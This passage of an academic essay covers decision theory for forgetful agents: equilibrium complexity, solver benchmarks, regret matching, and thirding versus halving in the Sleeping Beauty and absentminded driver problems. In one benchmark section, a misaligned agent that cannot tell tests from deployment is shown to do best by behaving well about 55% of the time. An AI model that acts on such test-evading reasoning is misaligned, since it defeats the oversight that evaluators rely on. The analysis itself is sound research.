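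### Equilibria are easier to find, up to a point

A single agent that can randomize always has a CDT equilibrium, so the difficulty lies in finding one. Several classes of search problem contain only problems that always have a solution, and they differ in the argument that guarantees it. PLS relies on the fact that stepwise improvement has to stop somewhere. PPAD relies on a fixed-point argument, like the one that proves Nash equilibria exist. CLS (*continuous local search*) covers problems that one could solve by moving uphill on a smooth, bounded landscape until no small step leads higher. It contains exactly the problems in both PLS and PPAD.

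CDT equilibria fit this description, since they are the KKT points of ex ante utility. In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues proved that finding an approximate one is *CLS-complete*, meaning that the problem is in CLS and is at least as hard as every other problem in CLS. Their proof that it is in CLS requires that one can compute a number λ > 0 such that, under any plan, the visit frequency of each information set is either zero or at least λ.

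The condition is there because the value of an action at an information set is a slope of U divided by the visit frequency. If the agent visits a set once in a million plays, an error of one millionth in the slope becomes an error of 1 in the value. The driver visits 1 + p intersections on average, so λ = 1 works for him. If the agent can reach a set only by taking a particular action, no λ exists, because the agent can make that action's probability arbitrarily small. *Imperfect-Recall Games* avoids the condition by measuring the error in ex ante value.

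Both hardness results leave open how precise the answer must be. An error of ε = 10⁻⁵⁰ takes a few characters to write, but a method whose running time grows with 1/ε would not finish in any practical amount of time. The table compares the problems at such fine precision and at coarse precision, where the running time may grow with a power of 1/ε.

| Problem for a single agent | Fine precision | Coarse precision |
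|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some plan reaches a target | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an EDT equilibrium, with a bounded number of actions per set | PLS-complete | polynomial time |
| Find a CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | polynomial time |

No fast algorithm is known for CLS-complete problems, such as finding a CDT equilibrium to many decimal places. But these problems are probably easier than NP-hard ones. If a problem in CLS were NP-hard, every "no" answer to an NP problem would also have evidence that can be checked quickly, which most researchers doubt. A CDT equilibrium is also easy to recognize, because we only need to check one pure action at a time. Checking an EDT equilibrium requires maximizing a polynomial over a whole simplex.

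The advantage disappears once the agent wants a good equilibrium rather than just any equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether some CDT equilibrium, or some EDT equilibrium, reaches a given ex ante utility. This is because every optimal plan is an equilibrium of both kinds, so the best equilibrium has the same ex ante utility as an optimal plan, and a method for finding the best equilibrium would also find an optimal plan.

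### Sixty-one test problems

Worst cases are a poor guide to the problems that an agent is likely to face. The 2026 benchmark of Tewolde and colleagues has 61 problems of three types, whose trees have between 86 and about 23 million points.

Twenty are simulation problems, in which a tester tries out an agent before deploying it, and the agent cannot tell a test from the real thing. In a small example, a misaligned agent gets 10 if it behaves badly once deployed, 1 if it behaves well, and 0 if a test catches it. Suppose the tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 4/5. An agent that behaves well with probability g then has the ex ante utility

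(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) · (10 − 9g),

where the first factor is its chance of deployment. Always behaving badly is worth 2 and always behaving well is worth 1. The best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth about 2.43. Larger problems of this type have several test scenarios and several rounds after deployment.

Another 23 are detection problems with a privacy rule. The agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, who are connected to one another. It remembers the ones it has found but has to forget everyone else it asked, so it may ask the same unsuitable person twice. Tewolde and colleagues compare this to playing Battleship while remembering hits and forgetting misses. The remaining 18 problems are random trees with random payoffs between 0 and 1, included in case the other examples happen to suit one method.

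Gurobi guarantees an optimal plan if it finishes, and it finished on 17 of the 61 problems. None of those had more than about 100,000 points for simulation problems or 20,000 for the other types. The other methods only look for KKT points. They stopped when the possible first-order gain fell to one millionth, when they reached 6,000 rounds, or when they ran out of time (usually four hours). The table gives the value each method reached and the time it took. For gradient descent and regret matching, these are medians over twelve random starting plans.

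| Problem and tree size | Gurobi | Gradient descent | Regret matching | Regret matching+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 13,000 | 10.38 in 4 min | 10.38 in 0.7 s | 10.38 in 1 s | 10.38 in 1 s |
| Random, 24,000 | 0.72, unfinished | 0.66 in 7 min | 0.66 in 27 s | 0.66 in 1 min |
| Random, 42,000 | 0.69, unfinished | 0.55, unfinished | 0.65, unfinished | 0.65 in 6 min |
| Simulation, 540,000 | 6.41, unfinished | 8.54 in 48 s | 8.54 in 19 s | 8.54 in 19 s |
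| Detection, 2.2 million | no plan | 16.20, unfinished | 16.36 in 2 h 22 min | 16.36 in 3 h 13 min |
| Simulation, 4 million | no plan | 14.01 in 45 min | 14.01 in 12 min | 14.01 in 7 min |
| Random, 23 million | no plan | 0.94 in 3 h 37 min | 0.98 in 23 min | 0.96 in 23 min |

Regret matching+, a variant of regret matching, met the stopping tolerance on 90% of the problems, compared with 72% for gradient descent. It achieved or tied for the best value among all the methods tested on 70% of the problems, compared with 44% for gradient descent. When both finished, regret matching+ was usually two to twenty times faster, though gradient descent was faster on a few problems. The larger gaps in running time come from problems that gradient descent did not finish.

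AMSGrad, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, met the tolerance on 98% of the problems. It was very fast on the large detection problems but tended to stop at worse plans there. On the detection problem with 2.2 million points, it finished in 23 minutes with a value of 15.87.

On the detection and simulation problems that Gurobi solved, the faster methods also found optimal plans. They did less well on the random trees. On one with about 7,000 points, Gurobi took 25 minutes to find a plan worth 0.53, while gradient descent and regret matching settled within seconds on plans worth 0.49 or 0.50. NP-hardness gives reason to expect such cases, but not to expect their absence from the other two types of problem.

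### One update, two methods

The driver's problem is small enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose he starts at p = 1/2, where the derivatives of U are 3 for continuing and 2 for exiting. Gradient descent multiplies each derivative by a *learning rate*, adds the result to the matching probability, and then moves to the nearest permitted plan. At a rate of 0.1, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.7. Subtracting 0.25 from each makes them add up to 1 again, so the new p is 0.55. Each further step removes 30% of the remaining distance to 2/3.

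The choice of rate matters a great deal. At a rate of 0.01, each step removes only 3% of the remaining distance to the best plan. At a rate of 1, the driver goes from 1/2 to always continuing, then alternates forever between never and always continuing. A rate of 1/3 would take him to the best plan in one step, but he would have to know the shape of the curve already to choose it. Tewolde and colleagues ran gradient descent at four rates, from 1 down to 0.001, and reported the most successful.

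Regret matching has no learning rate to choose. As before, its first update takes the driver from p = 1/2 to always continuing, with running regret totals of +0.5 for continuing and −0.5 for exiting. Regret matching+ is the same except that it resets negative totals to zero. The next update is as follows.

1. At p = 1, the derivatives are 2 for continuing and 4 for exiting, and the plan averages 2.
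2. Continuing would have earned 0 more than the plan, and exiting would have earned 2 more.
3. The totals become 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 for continuing and 0 + 2 = 2 for exiting.
4. The new probability of continuing is 0.5/(0.5 + 2) = 0.2.

Plain regret matching would have carried the −0.5 forward and arrived at 0.25. From 0.2, the next three values of p are about 0.656, 0.664 and 0.666. Multiplying every payoff by ten would leave all these plans unchanged, because it multiplies all the totals by ten, but it would make gradient descent at a rate of 0.1 start to swing back and forth.

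Resetting the totals determines whether the method has a good worst case. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret matching+ always gets close to a KKT point, and hence to a CDT equilibrium. With one information set, the number of rounds needed grows at most as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted first-order gain. With several sets and totals that start at zero, the proven bound is only 1/ε⁸.

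Plain regret matching can need exponentially many rounds. If an action has a total of −1,000 and from now on earns 1 more per round than the plan, plain regret matching will not try it for another 1,000 rounds, while regret matching+ starts using it after one. Anagnostides and colleagues construct games for two players with identical payoffs in which these waits keep growing. Such a game is equivalent to a decision problem for one agent that chooses twice and forgets its first choice.

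Either version can end at a bad plan. Consider an agent that faces the same information set four times and earns 16 for going left twice and then right twice, and nothing otherwise. If it goes left with probability x, its utility is 16x²(1 − x)², which is highest at x = 1/2, with a value of 1. Tewolde and colleagues use this function to show how regret matching can overshoot. From any start between 0 and 1 other than 1/2, the first update gives only one action a positive total, so the agent jumps to a pure plan worth 0 and never leaves, because the slope there is zero. The driver's first update also sent him to a pure plan, but he came back because his slope at p = 1 is not zero. Gradient descent with small steps would find the best plan here if it started near enough, but for other functions regret matching succeeds and gradient descent fails.

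### What a hard search leaves unchanged

*Imperfect-Recall Games* asks whether the relative ease of finding CDT equilibria makes CDT reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. This relative ease is a reason to search for KKT points. An agent that cannot find the best plan, and can only make small changes to its current one, can sensibly stop at a plan that no small change improves.

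The best plan is still the agent's goal even when it is hard to find. Comparing two given plans is easy, since the agent can compute the ex ante utility of each in a single pass through the tree. It can therefore run a fast method from many starting points and keep whichever resulting plan has the highest ex ante utility, as a defender of ex ante optimality would advise.

On the random tree with 24,000 points, regret matching reached a plan worth 0.66 that passes the CDT test to within a millionth. Gurobi had found a plan worth 0.72 when it reached its time limit. Nobody has shown that this second plan passes the test, but an agent choosing between the two would have no reason to check before picking it, because it is worth more.

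## Thirding, halving and the choices they lead to

An agent can compare plans by their ex ante utility without any belief about where it is. The equilibrium tests do require such beliefs, which are formed by generalized thirding for the CDT test and by generalized double halving for the EDT test. If the agent swaps these rules, different and usually worse plans pass the tests. Several writers have used such results to argue that one of the rules correctly describes what a forgetful agent should believe.

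### Counting visits and counting runs

Suppose an agent goes through the same decision problem a very large number of times, M, and always follows the plan x. Play passes through the decision point h in about M · P(h) of these runs, so the agent visits the information set I about M · F(I) times in all. The share of its visits that take place at h is

M · P(h) / [M · F(I)] = P(h)/F(I),

which is generalized thirding.

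Generalized double halving counts runs instead of visits. Of M runs, about M · Q(I) visit I at least once. If the path to an end point z passes through I, about M · P(z) of these runs end at z, a share of P(z)/Q(I). This share is the probability of the whole path to z. To form a belief about location, the agent then divides each path's share equally among the visits to I on that path.

In 1,000 runs of the Sleeping Beauty experiment, the coin lands heads in about 500 runs, which account for about 500 of the 1,500 awakenings. The probability of heads is therefore 1/3 if we count awakenings (thirding) and 1/2 if we count runs (halving). In 900 nights on his best plan, the driver reaches the disastrous area 300 times, home 200 times and the motel 400 times. He visits the first intersection 900 times and the second 600 times, so under thirding he is at the first with probability 900/1,500 = 3/5.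 Halving counts each night once and assigns to the first intersection all of the 300 nights when he exits there and half of the 600 nights when he visits both, for a probability of 600/900 = 2/3.

Thirding and halving each match a real frequency, so appealing to the long run does not decide between them. Thirders and halfers agree about how often everything happens but disagree about whether a belief held on waking should match the frequency across awakenings or across experiments.

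The word "double" refers to a dispute among halfers. Before Beauty knows the day, a halfer gives 1/2 to heads, 1/4 to "tails and Monday" and 1/4 to "tails and Tuesday". If she then learns that it is Monday, the philosopher David Lewis would have her rule out the last possibility and keep the proportions of the rest, which raises heads to 2/3. A double halfer applies the rule afresh to the new information and stays at 1/2. Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed in 2008 that Lewis's version is easy to exploit. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins 10 on tails and loses 9 on heads. On Monday, once she knows the day, she accepts another that wins 6 on heads and loses 11 on tails. In total, she loses 3 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails.

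### One bet at every awakening

At each awakening, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins x if the coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails. She cannot tell her awakenings apart, so under a pure plan she either always accepts or always declines. If she always accepts, she wins x once after heads and loses 1 twice after tails, so her ex ante utility is ½x − 1. The bet is worth taking only if x exceeds 2.

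| Way of choosing | Belief in heads | Value of accepting | Accepts if x exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 1/3 | ⅓ · x − ⅔ · 1 | 2 |
| EDT with halving | 1/2 | ½ · x − ½ · 2 | 2 |
| CDT with halving | 1/2 | ½ · x − ½ · 1 | 1 |
| EDT with thirding | 1/3 | ⅓ · x − ⅔ · 2 | 4 |

As before, a causal reasoner counts only the present bet, and an evidential reasoner counts the bets at both awakenings. Suppose instead that tails led to n awakenings. The correct calculation includes the number of awakenings once. A causal thirder includes it in her belief and an evidential halfer includes it in the stakes, so both have a threshold of n. A causal halfer leaves it out and has a threshold of 1, while an evidential thirder includes it twice and has a threshold of n². With ten awakenings after tails, the evidential thirder would refuse to risk 1 at each awakening for a prize of 99, even though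 a prize of 11 would be enough to make the bet profitable on average.

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, proves the general result for bets like this one. Let P(w) be the probability of a course of events w, N(w) the number of awakenings in it, and X(w) what the bet pays at each of them. Causal thirders and evidential halfers both accept exactly when

Σ P(w) · N(w) · X(w) > 0,

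and this sum is also the ex ante utility of always accepting. In the causal thirder's calculation, N(w) comes from the belief, which is proportional to P(w) · N(w). In the evidential halfer's, it comes from the payoff, which is N(w) · X(w).

### The same four pairings on the road

For the driver, the usual pairings both give p = 2/3. To pair CDT with halving, we keep the CDT test and change only the belief about where he is. If he continues with probability p, halving puts him at the second intersection with probability p/2 and at the first with probability 1 − p/2. Exiting is worth 4 at the second intersection and 0 at the first, so

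V(exit) = 4 · p/2 = 2p.

Continuing is worth 4 − 3p at the first intersection and 1 at the second, so

V(continue) = (1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) + p/2 = 4 − 4.5p + 1.5p².

The two values are equal when 3p² − 13p + 8 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is p = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.743. Continuing is better below this point and exiting is better above it, so no other plan passes the test.

To pair EDT with thirding, suppose the driver continues with probability q at every intersection and weights each night by the number of intersections he visits. The nights that end at home or at the motel count twice, and the rest are worth 0, so he values q at

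[2 · 4q(1 − q) + 2 · q²]/(1 + q) = (8q − 6q²)/(1 + q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives q² + 2q = 4/3, so q = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.528.

| Way of choosing | Continues with probability | Ex ante utility |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| EDT with halving | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| CDT with halving | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT with thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |

The causal halfer continues too often because he gives too little weight to being at the second intersection, where exiting is worth 4. The evidential thirder's expression equals 2U(q)/(1 + q), so he maximizes his expected payoff divided by the number of intersections he expects to visit. Visiting fewer intersections can raise this ratio even when it lowers the payoff. Increasing q from 0.528 to 2/3 would raise his ex ante utility by about 5% but his expected number of visits by about 9%.

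Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, works through the same four pairings. He gets 2/3 for the usual two and 0.528 for the evidential thirder, but his causal halfer has no stable plan. If this driver expects to continue with a probability below 0.743, he should continue for certain, and if the probability is higher, he should exit for certain. At 0.743 the two actions are equally good, but using a coin to choose between them is worse than either.

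The difference comes from what the driver believes about the coin he is about to toss. Suppose the coin tells him to continue with probability b. A halfer gives 1 − b to being at the first intersection with a coin that says exit, b/2 to being there with a coin that says continue, and b/2 to being at the second. Given that he is at the first intersection, the coin will therefore tell him to continue with probability

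(b/2)/(1 − b/2) = b/(2 − b),

which is less than b unless b is 0 or 1. For a coin with b = 2/3 it is only 1/2. Schwarz uses this conditional belief to value the toss, as Lewis's kind of halfer would. The calculation above instead assumes that a coin with b = 2/3 has a 2/3 chance of saying "continue" wherever he tosses it, which is the double halfer's view. The two calculations agree about pure actions, where there is no coin to disagree about. They therefore share the number 0.743, where continuing and exiting are each worth 1.49. But in Schwarz's calculation the coin is worth only 1.32.

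Schwarz's blog post *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* gives a variant with simpler payoffs. Getting home is worth 1 and everything else 0, so the best plan is to toss a fair coin, which has an ex ante utility of 1/4. A causal halfer who has settled on the fair coin also values it at 1/4 on the road, but values continuing at 3/8. (The post gives 1/2 because of an arithmetic error.) Once he has decided to continue, he is certain he will miss his exit, and any other choice looks better. Randomizing does not remove the instability here, though it usually does, as when someone is fleeing an enemy who predicts where he will go.

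Thirders, like halfers, have to assign some tosses a probability that differs from the coin's known bias, which is strange. Schwarz shows this with a version of Sleeping Beauty in which a fair coin is tossed on each day she wakes. A Lewisian halfer gives tails 1/2 on Monday's toss but 3/8 on today's, while a thirder gives it 2/3 on Monday's toss and 1/2 on today's. A causal reasoner at an intersection is deciding about the current toss, and thirding gives that toss its known chance.

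### Sure losses for the wrong pairings

Piccione and Rubinstein's money pump uses a bet with a gain of 1.1 and a loss of 1. If the gain comes on heads and the loss on tails, a causal halfer values the bet at ½ · 1.1 − ½ · 1 = 0.05 and takes it at every awakening. But tails makes her lose twice, so she averages ½ · 1.1 − ½ · 2 = −0.45 per experiment, and a bookmaker who repeats the experiment will eventually take all her money.

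In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock turned the average loss into a certain one by adding a bet on Sunday. His bookmaker sleeps and forgets as Beauty does, so he knows nothing she doesn't, and he offers the second bet at every awakening. Briggs adds a matching Dutch book against evidential thirders. The table shows both Dutch books with Briggs's figures, including a bonus of 0.1 or 0.2 that makes each bet slightly attractive.

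| | Hitchcock, heads | Hitchcock, tails | Briggs, heads | Briggs, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −14.8 | +15.1 | +15.2 | −14.9 |
| Bet at each awakening | +10.1 | −9.9 | −19.9 | +5.1 |
| Number of awakenings | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | −4.7 | −4.7 | −4.7 | −4.7 |

Everyone accepts the Sunday bets, which are worth 0.15. A causal halfer values Hitchcock's second bet at ½ · 10.1 − ½ · 9.9 = 0.1 and accepts it. An evidential halfer counts the loss on tails twice, values the bet at −4.85, and declines. In Briggs's book, an evidential thirder counts the gain on tails twice, values the second bet at ⅓ · (−19.9) + ⅔ · 10.2 = 0.17, and accepts. A causal thirder declines the second bet in both books. Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

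A bookmaker who bets with Beauty on Sunday and again after she wakes must offer the second bet at every awakening. Joseph Halpern proposed a Dutch book against thirders in which Beauty wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails in Sunday's bet, then loses 20 on heads and wins 10 on tails in Monday's. With small bonuses added so that she accepts both bets, she loses almost 5 either way. But Hitchcock points out that the bookmaker must also decide whether to offer the second bet on Tuesday. If he does, she comes out about 5 ahead on tails. If he offers it only on Monday and she knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her belief in heads then rises to 1/2, and she refuses. Briggs therefore requires that a Dutch book work against someone who knows the whole schedule of bets.

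### When the payoffs do not add up

What Beauty gains from a bet at one awakening does not depend on whether she takes a bet at another. Roughly, a game is *additive* if the payoffs from separate awakenings add up. Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that a causal thirder always maximizes her ex ante expected payoff in additive games, while a causal halfer sometimes fails to.

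The identity behind the CDT test shows why thirding works here. Suppose each visit brings a payoff r(h, a) that depends only on the point h and the action a there, and the agent's actions do not affect which points it visits. If there is one information set, then

U = Σ P(h) · Σ x(a) · r(h, a) = F(I) · Σ x(a) · V(a),

where x(a) is the probability of action a. U is now a weighted average of the values V(a), multiplied by a constant, so the action with the highest value is also the best plan. The second-order terms that separated single deviations from changes of plan have disappeared.

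A causal thirder can also lose when the payoffs interact. *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz 2025) describes a bet on Sunday that wins 8 on heads and loses 7 on tails, followed by a deal that Beauty can accept at any awakening. If the coin landed heads and she accepts, she loses 9. If it landed tails, she wins a total of 6, but only if she accepts at both awakenings. If she takes the Sunday bet and always accepts the deal, she loses 1 however the coin lands.

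Let r be the probability, given tails, that she accepts at her other awakening. A causal thirder values accepting at

⅓ · (−9) + ⅔ · r · 6 = 4r − 3,

so she accepts if r is above 3/4. If she is certain that she accepts at her other awakening, then accepting now is worth 1 and she has no reason to change. If she is certain that she refuses there, refusing now is best. Both policies are stable, although always accepting the deal has an ex ante utility of ½ · (−9) + ½ · 6 = −1.5 and never accepting it has 0. Some causal decision theorists hold that an agent facing two stable choices must take the one with the higher expected utility. Since accepting looks worth 1 and refusing looks worth 0, they would require her to take the loss.

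This does not contradict Briggs's proof, which assumes that accepting a bet changes Beauty's wealth by the same amount whatever else is true. An evidential halfer values the deal at −1.5 and refuses it. A causal halfer also refuses it, because she values it at −1.5 even if r is 1, so the usual objection to causal halving is reversed here. Conitzer warns in general against drawing conclusions about beliefs from decision problems, because an odd choice can have a cause unrelated to the beliefs. Here the causal thirder chooses oddly because she takes her other acceptance as given, and she would still do so if she had a different belief about the coin.

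### Why the night looks better from the road

The driver's best plan has an expected payoff of 4/3 when he evaluates it in the bar. If he is a thirder, he expects 8/5 when he is at an intersection and following the plan, because he averages over visits to intersections instead of over nights. He can foresee this change in value, which Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern discussed in their contribution to the 1997 debate.

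A halfer's expectation stays at 4/3 only if he weighs whole nights. If he first splits his belief between the intersections and then uses the plan's chances for the rest of the drive, he expects ⅔ · 4/3 + ⅓ · 2 = 14/9, which is also more than 4/3. Schwarz's correction to the chance of the coin, b/(2 − b), brings the expectation back to 4/3. In his 2008 draft, the main argument for halving is that it keeps the expectation from rising. He says that a driver whose valuation is sure to rise can be exploited by someone who buys a coin from him before the trip and sells it back at a higher price on the road.

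Hitchcock's question about Tuesday also applies to this exploitation. Suppose a ticket pays the driver's payoff for the night. If a trader sells one ticket a night in the bar, the fair price is 4/3. If he sells one at every intersection, he sells 1,500 tickets over the 900 nights counted earlier. The driver buys two tickets on every night with a payoff, so the trader pays out the nights' total of 1,200 twice, and the fair price is 2,400/1,500 = 8/5. A thirder who pays 1.5 for each of these tickets makes money. If the trader sells only at the first intersection and the driver knows it, the driver can tell from the offer where he is, and the ticket is again worth 4/3 to him. An evidential halfer thinks the night is worth 4/3, but he also pays up to 8/5 for a ticket at every intersection because he expects to buy two tickets on the nights when they pay.

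The change in value also doesn't depend on having a choice to make. A forgetful passenger, like the one in the title of Aumann, Hart and Perry's companion paper, could share the driver's payoffs but decide nothing. If he is a thirder, his expectation also rises to 8/5 at each intersection. He has no plan to revise, so the rise cannot be a sign that the plan was wrong. Rabinowicz (2003), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, similarly holds that the driver's evaluation does change, even though he expected the change in circumstances all along, but that he only seems to be in danger of abandoning the plan.

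### Two coins

Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015) raises a difficulty for halving that does not involve bets. Researchers toss two fair coins, then wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, whatever the results. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she cannot tell the coins apart, and by Tuesday she has forgotten Monday's awakening. When she wakes and sees heads, she must judge how likely it is that the two coins landed the same way.

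When she sees heads, it seems obvious that the coins match with probability 1/2, since one fair coin tells her nothing about whether another matches it. Thirding gives this answer. Among the equally likely awakenings with heads, two belong to "both heads", one to "heads then tails" and one to "tails then heads", so the probability is 2/4. Generalized double halving gives 1/3. It keeps every course of events in which she sees heads at least once, which leaves the same three, each with probability 1/3, and the coins match only in "both heads". By symmetry, she would also answer 1/3 if she saw tails.

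The halfer thus violates *Reflection*, the principle that one's present belief should equal the belief one expects to have later. On Sunday she gives the match a probability of 1/2, but she is certain she will soon give it 1/3. Thirders violate Reflection in the original problem, where their probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and halfers have often objected to this. Conitzer strengthens the case against the halfer by having the researchers tell Beauty the day shortly after she sees the coin. Her answer then returns to 1/2 whichever day they name. She can foresee this change while she is awake, and she forgets nothing between the two answers.

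A halfer could change the rule and treat the present awakening as a random draw from all the awakenings that actually take place. The chance of seeing heads is then 1 if both coins are heads and 1/2 if only one is, so the probability of a match is

¼/(¼ + ⅛ + ⅛) = 1/2.

But suppose the researchers let her sleep through the days on which the coin lands tails. She now sees heads at every awakening, so the chance of seeing heads is 1 in all three cases, and the rule gives 1/3 again. Under this rule, her belief on seeing heads depends on whether she would have been woken on tails days. A thirder answers 1/2 in both versions.

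The evidential halfer's odd answer of 1/3 implies that a match is only half as likely as a mismatch, but she still bets on a match at the right odds. Suppose that whenever Beauty sees heads, she can bet to win w if the coins match and lose l if they do not. If she always accepts, she wins twice when both coins are heads and loses once when only one is. Her ex ante utility is ¼ · 2w − ½ · l, so she should accept when w exceeds l. An evidential halfer who evaluates the policy of accepting every time she sees heads calculates ⅓ · 2w − ⅔ · l, so she also accepts when w exceeds l.

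The repaired rule gives a more plausible belief but does worse, because that belief doesn't fit either decision theory in both versions. In the version where Beauty always wakes, an evidential reasoner who gives the match probability 1/2 calculates ½ · 2w − ½ · l and accepts whenever w is more than half of l. To bet correctly, she would need CDT in that version and EDT in the version where she sleeps through tails. The original rule fits EDT in both versions because it weights each path by its ordinary probability and counts the number of visits only in the payoffs. That is a good reason to use it in the EDT test, but a poor reason to think that it describes what Beauty should believe about the coins.

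### Does any of this make thirding true?

The betting arguments cannot establish thirding on their own, because a causal thirder and an evidential halfer accept the same bets. The results give someone who already accepts CDT a strong practical reason to be a thirder, but someone who accepts EDT can read them as support for halving. Conitzer, who proved the theorem about additive games in the thirder's favour, concludes that it does not necessarily settle the issue.

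Measuring the accuracy of beliefs leads to a similar division. Suppose Beauty gives heads the probability h at every awakening, and let her error be (1 − h)² if the coin landed heads and h² if it landed tails. If we add up the errors of all her awakenings, the expected total is

½ · (1 − h)² + ½ · 2h²,

which is smallest at h = 1/3. If we average the errors within each run of the experiment, the 2 disappears and the minimum is at h = 1/2. Briggs argues that causal reasoners should care about the total and evidential reasoners about the average. The number of awakenings has moved from the payoffs to the errors, but the choice is the same as before.

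Schwarz (2025) tries to settle the choice between total and average error without relying on bets. In his example, a machine will scan and destroy Fred tonight, then recreate him on one moon if a coin lands heads or on two moons if it lands tails. If we add up the errors, Fred should wake up with credence 2/3 in tails. By the same reasoning, anyone unsure whether people constantly split into copies should grow increasingly confident that they do, without receiving any evidence. Schwarz finds this unacceptable and averages the errors instead, which gives Beauty a credence of 1/2.

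Yet he also thinks that Beauty's evidence supports heads only to degree 1/3. Before she takes into account that she is awake, the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday are equally likely. Being awake rules out "heads and Tuesday", and only one of the three remaining combinations has heads. In his view, 1/3 is what her present evidence supports, while 1/2 is the answer to how her Sunday beliefs should develop when she may be about to lose information. He holds that earlier beliefs should constrain later ones, so he settles on 1/2, in Lewis's version. This leaves him open to the Dutch books against causal halfers. He accepts that they work, but replies that an agent whose memory is erased cannot meet the ideal standards anyway, so it is no surprise that she can be exploited.

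Schwarz's account also has trouble with what Beauty should believe after the experiment. Kenny Easwaran asked him how confident she should be in heads on Wednesday, when the answer seems to be 1/2 again. If tails splits her into a Monday self and a Tuesday self, only the Tuesday self continues into Wednesday. Half of the probability of tails then disappears, and the probability of heads should rise to 2/3. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz answers that the Monday self is not a separate person whose survival is in question. An evidential Beauty planning her Wednesday belief knows that she will form it exactly once whichever way the coin landed, so she should plan on 1/2. That answer is reasonable, but it weakens the comparison with Fred, which provided much of the support for averaging.

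Other recent work favours thirding. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, argues that the problem fits within a standard Bayesian framework, where thirding satisfies the usual principles of rationality and is therefore not vulnerable to Dutch books. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty dreams and, while dreaming, gives heads probability 1/2. By principles that Lewisian halfers accept, her belief in heads must fall below 1/2 when she learns that the researchers have woken her today. It would fall to 1/3, for example, if in her dream she had given equal probability to the four combinations of coin result and day. Ackermans also argues that Schwarz's defence of halving fails.

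The argument from being awake seems a better reason to believe 1/3 than any of the bets, because it does not depend on what Beauty will do with the belief. It also extends to the driver, if he treats two moments of the night as equally likely to be the present one. At the earlier moment he is certainly at an intersection, and at the later one he is at an intersection with probability p and in the disastrous area otherwise. When he sees an intersection, he should therefore believe it is the first one with probability ½/(½ + ½p) = 1/(1 + p), which is generalized thirding. A halfer can object to treating the two moments as equally likely, because nobody picked the present moment at random from the night.

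The CDT test does not depend on this dispute. The proof that optimal plans pass it uses P(h) only as a weight, and dividing by F(I) does not change how the actions compare. A driver convinced that halving is right about where he is can therefore still run the test. He multiplies what he would gain at each intersection by the probability of reaching it, adds up the results, and gets 2/3.

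## Poor plans that pass the test

With the driver's original payoffs, only his best plan passes the CDT test, because his ex ante utility has a single flat point, which is its peak. With other payoffs, plans that nobody would choose in the bar can also pass.

### A driver who should never exit

Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second exit 0 and the end of the highway 2. The driver's ex ante utility is then

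U(p) = 1 · (1 − p) + 0 · p(1 − p) + 2 · p² = 1 − p + 2p².

He should never exit. That earns him 2 for certain, the highest payoff in the tree, so his poor memory costs him nothing.

Under generalized thirding, exiting is worth 1 at the first intersection and 0 at the second, so V(exit) = 1/(1 + p). Continuing at the first intersection yields 2 only if he continues again, which he does with probability p, so it is worth 2p. Continuing at the second is worth 2. Hence V(continue) = (2p + 2p)/(1 + p) = 4p/(1 + p).

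| Plan | Belief in first intersection | V(exit) | V(continue) | U(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit, p = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p = 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| Never exit, p = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

All of these plans are CDT equilibria. With p = 1/4, the driver visits 1.25 intersections on average, so he gives probability 1/1.25 = 0.8 to being at the first and 0.2 to being at the second. Exiting is worth 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8, and continuing is worth 0.8 · ½ + 0.2 · 2 = 0.8, so he has no reason to change the odds.

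Yet p = 1/4 is the worst plan he has, worse even than always exiting. The slope of U is 4p − 1, which is zero at p = 1/4, but the curve opens upwards, so this point is its minimum.

Always exiting passes the test for a different reason. A driver with this plan is certain he is at the first intersection. If he continued this once, he would exit at the next intersection and get 0. He would have to continue twice to get 2, and he thinks he controls only one of the two moves.

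Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents, which turns the problem into a familiar one of coordination. With these payoffs, the agents get 2 if both continue, 1 if both exit and ½ on average if they differ, so each does best to match the other. Two people can be stuck with both exiting without either being irrational, since neither can improve the outcome alone. This excuse is harder to accept for a single driver, because both choices are his.

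An evidential reasoner values continuing with probability q at W(q) = 1 − q + 2q², whatever plan he started with. This value is highest at q = 1, so never exiting is the only EDT equilibrium.

### Two choices that hold each other in place

The EDT test does less well when the two moves belong to different information sets. In an example of Piccione and Rubinstein (their Example 3), an agent chooses left or right and then chooses again, having forgotten its first choice. *Imperfect-Recall Games* has a problem of the same form in which going right twice pays 2, going left twice pays 1, and one of each pays 0. If a and b are the probabilities of going right at the two sets,

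U = 2ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The plan to go left both times passes the test, although it earns half of what the agent could have earned. At the first information set, the agent expects to go left later, so going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0. At the second, it believes that it went left earlier, so the values are the same. Each choice is therefore best given the other.

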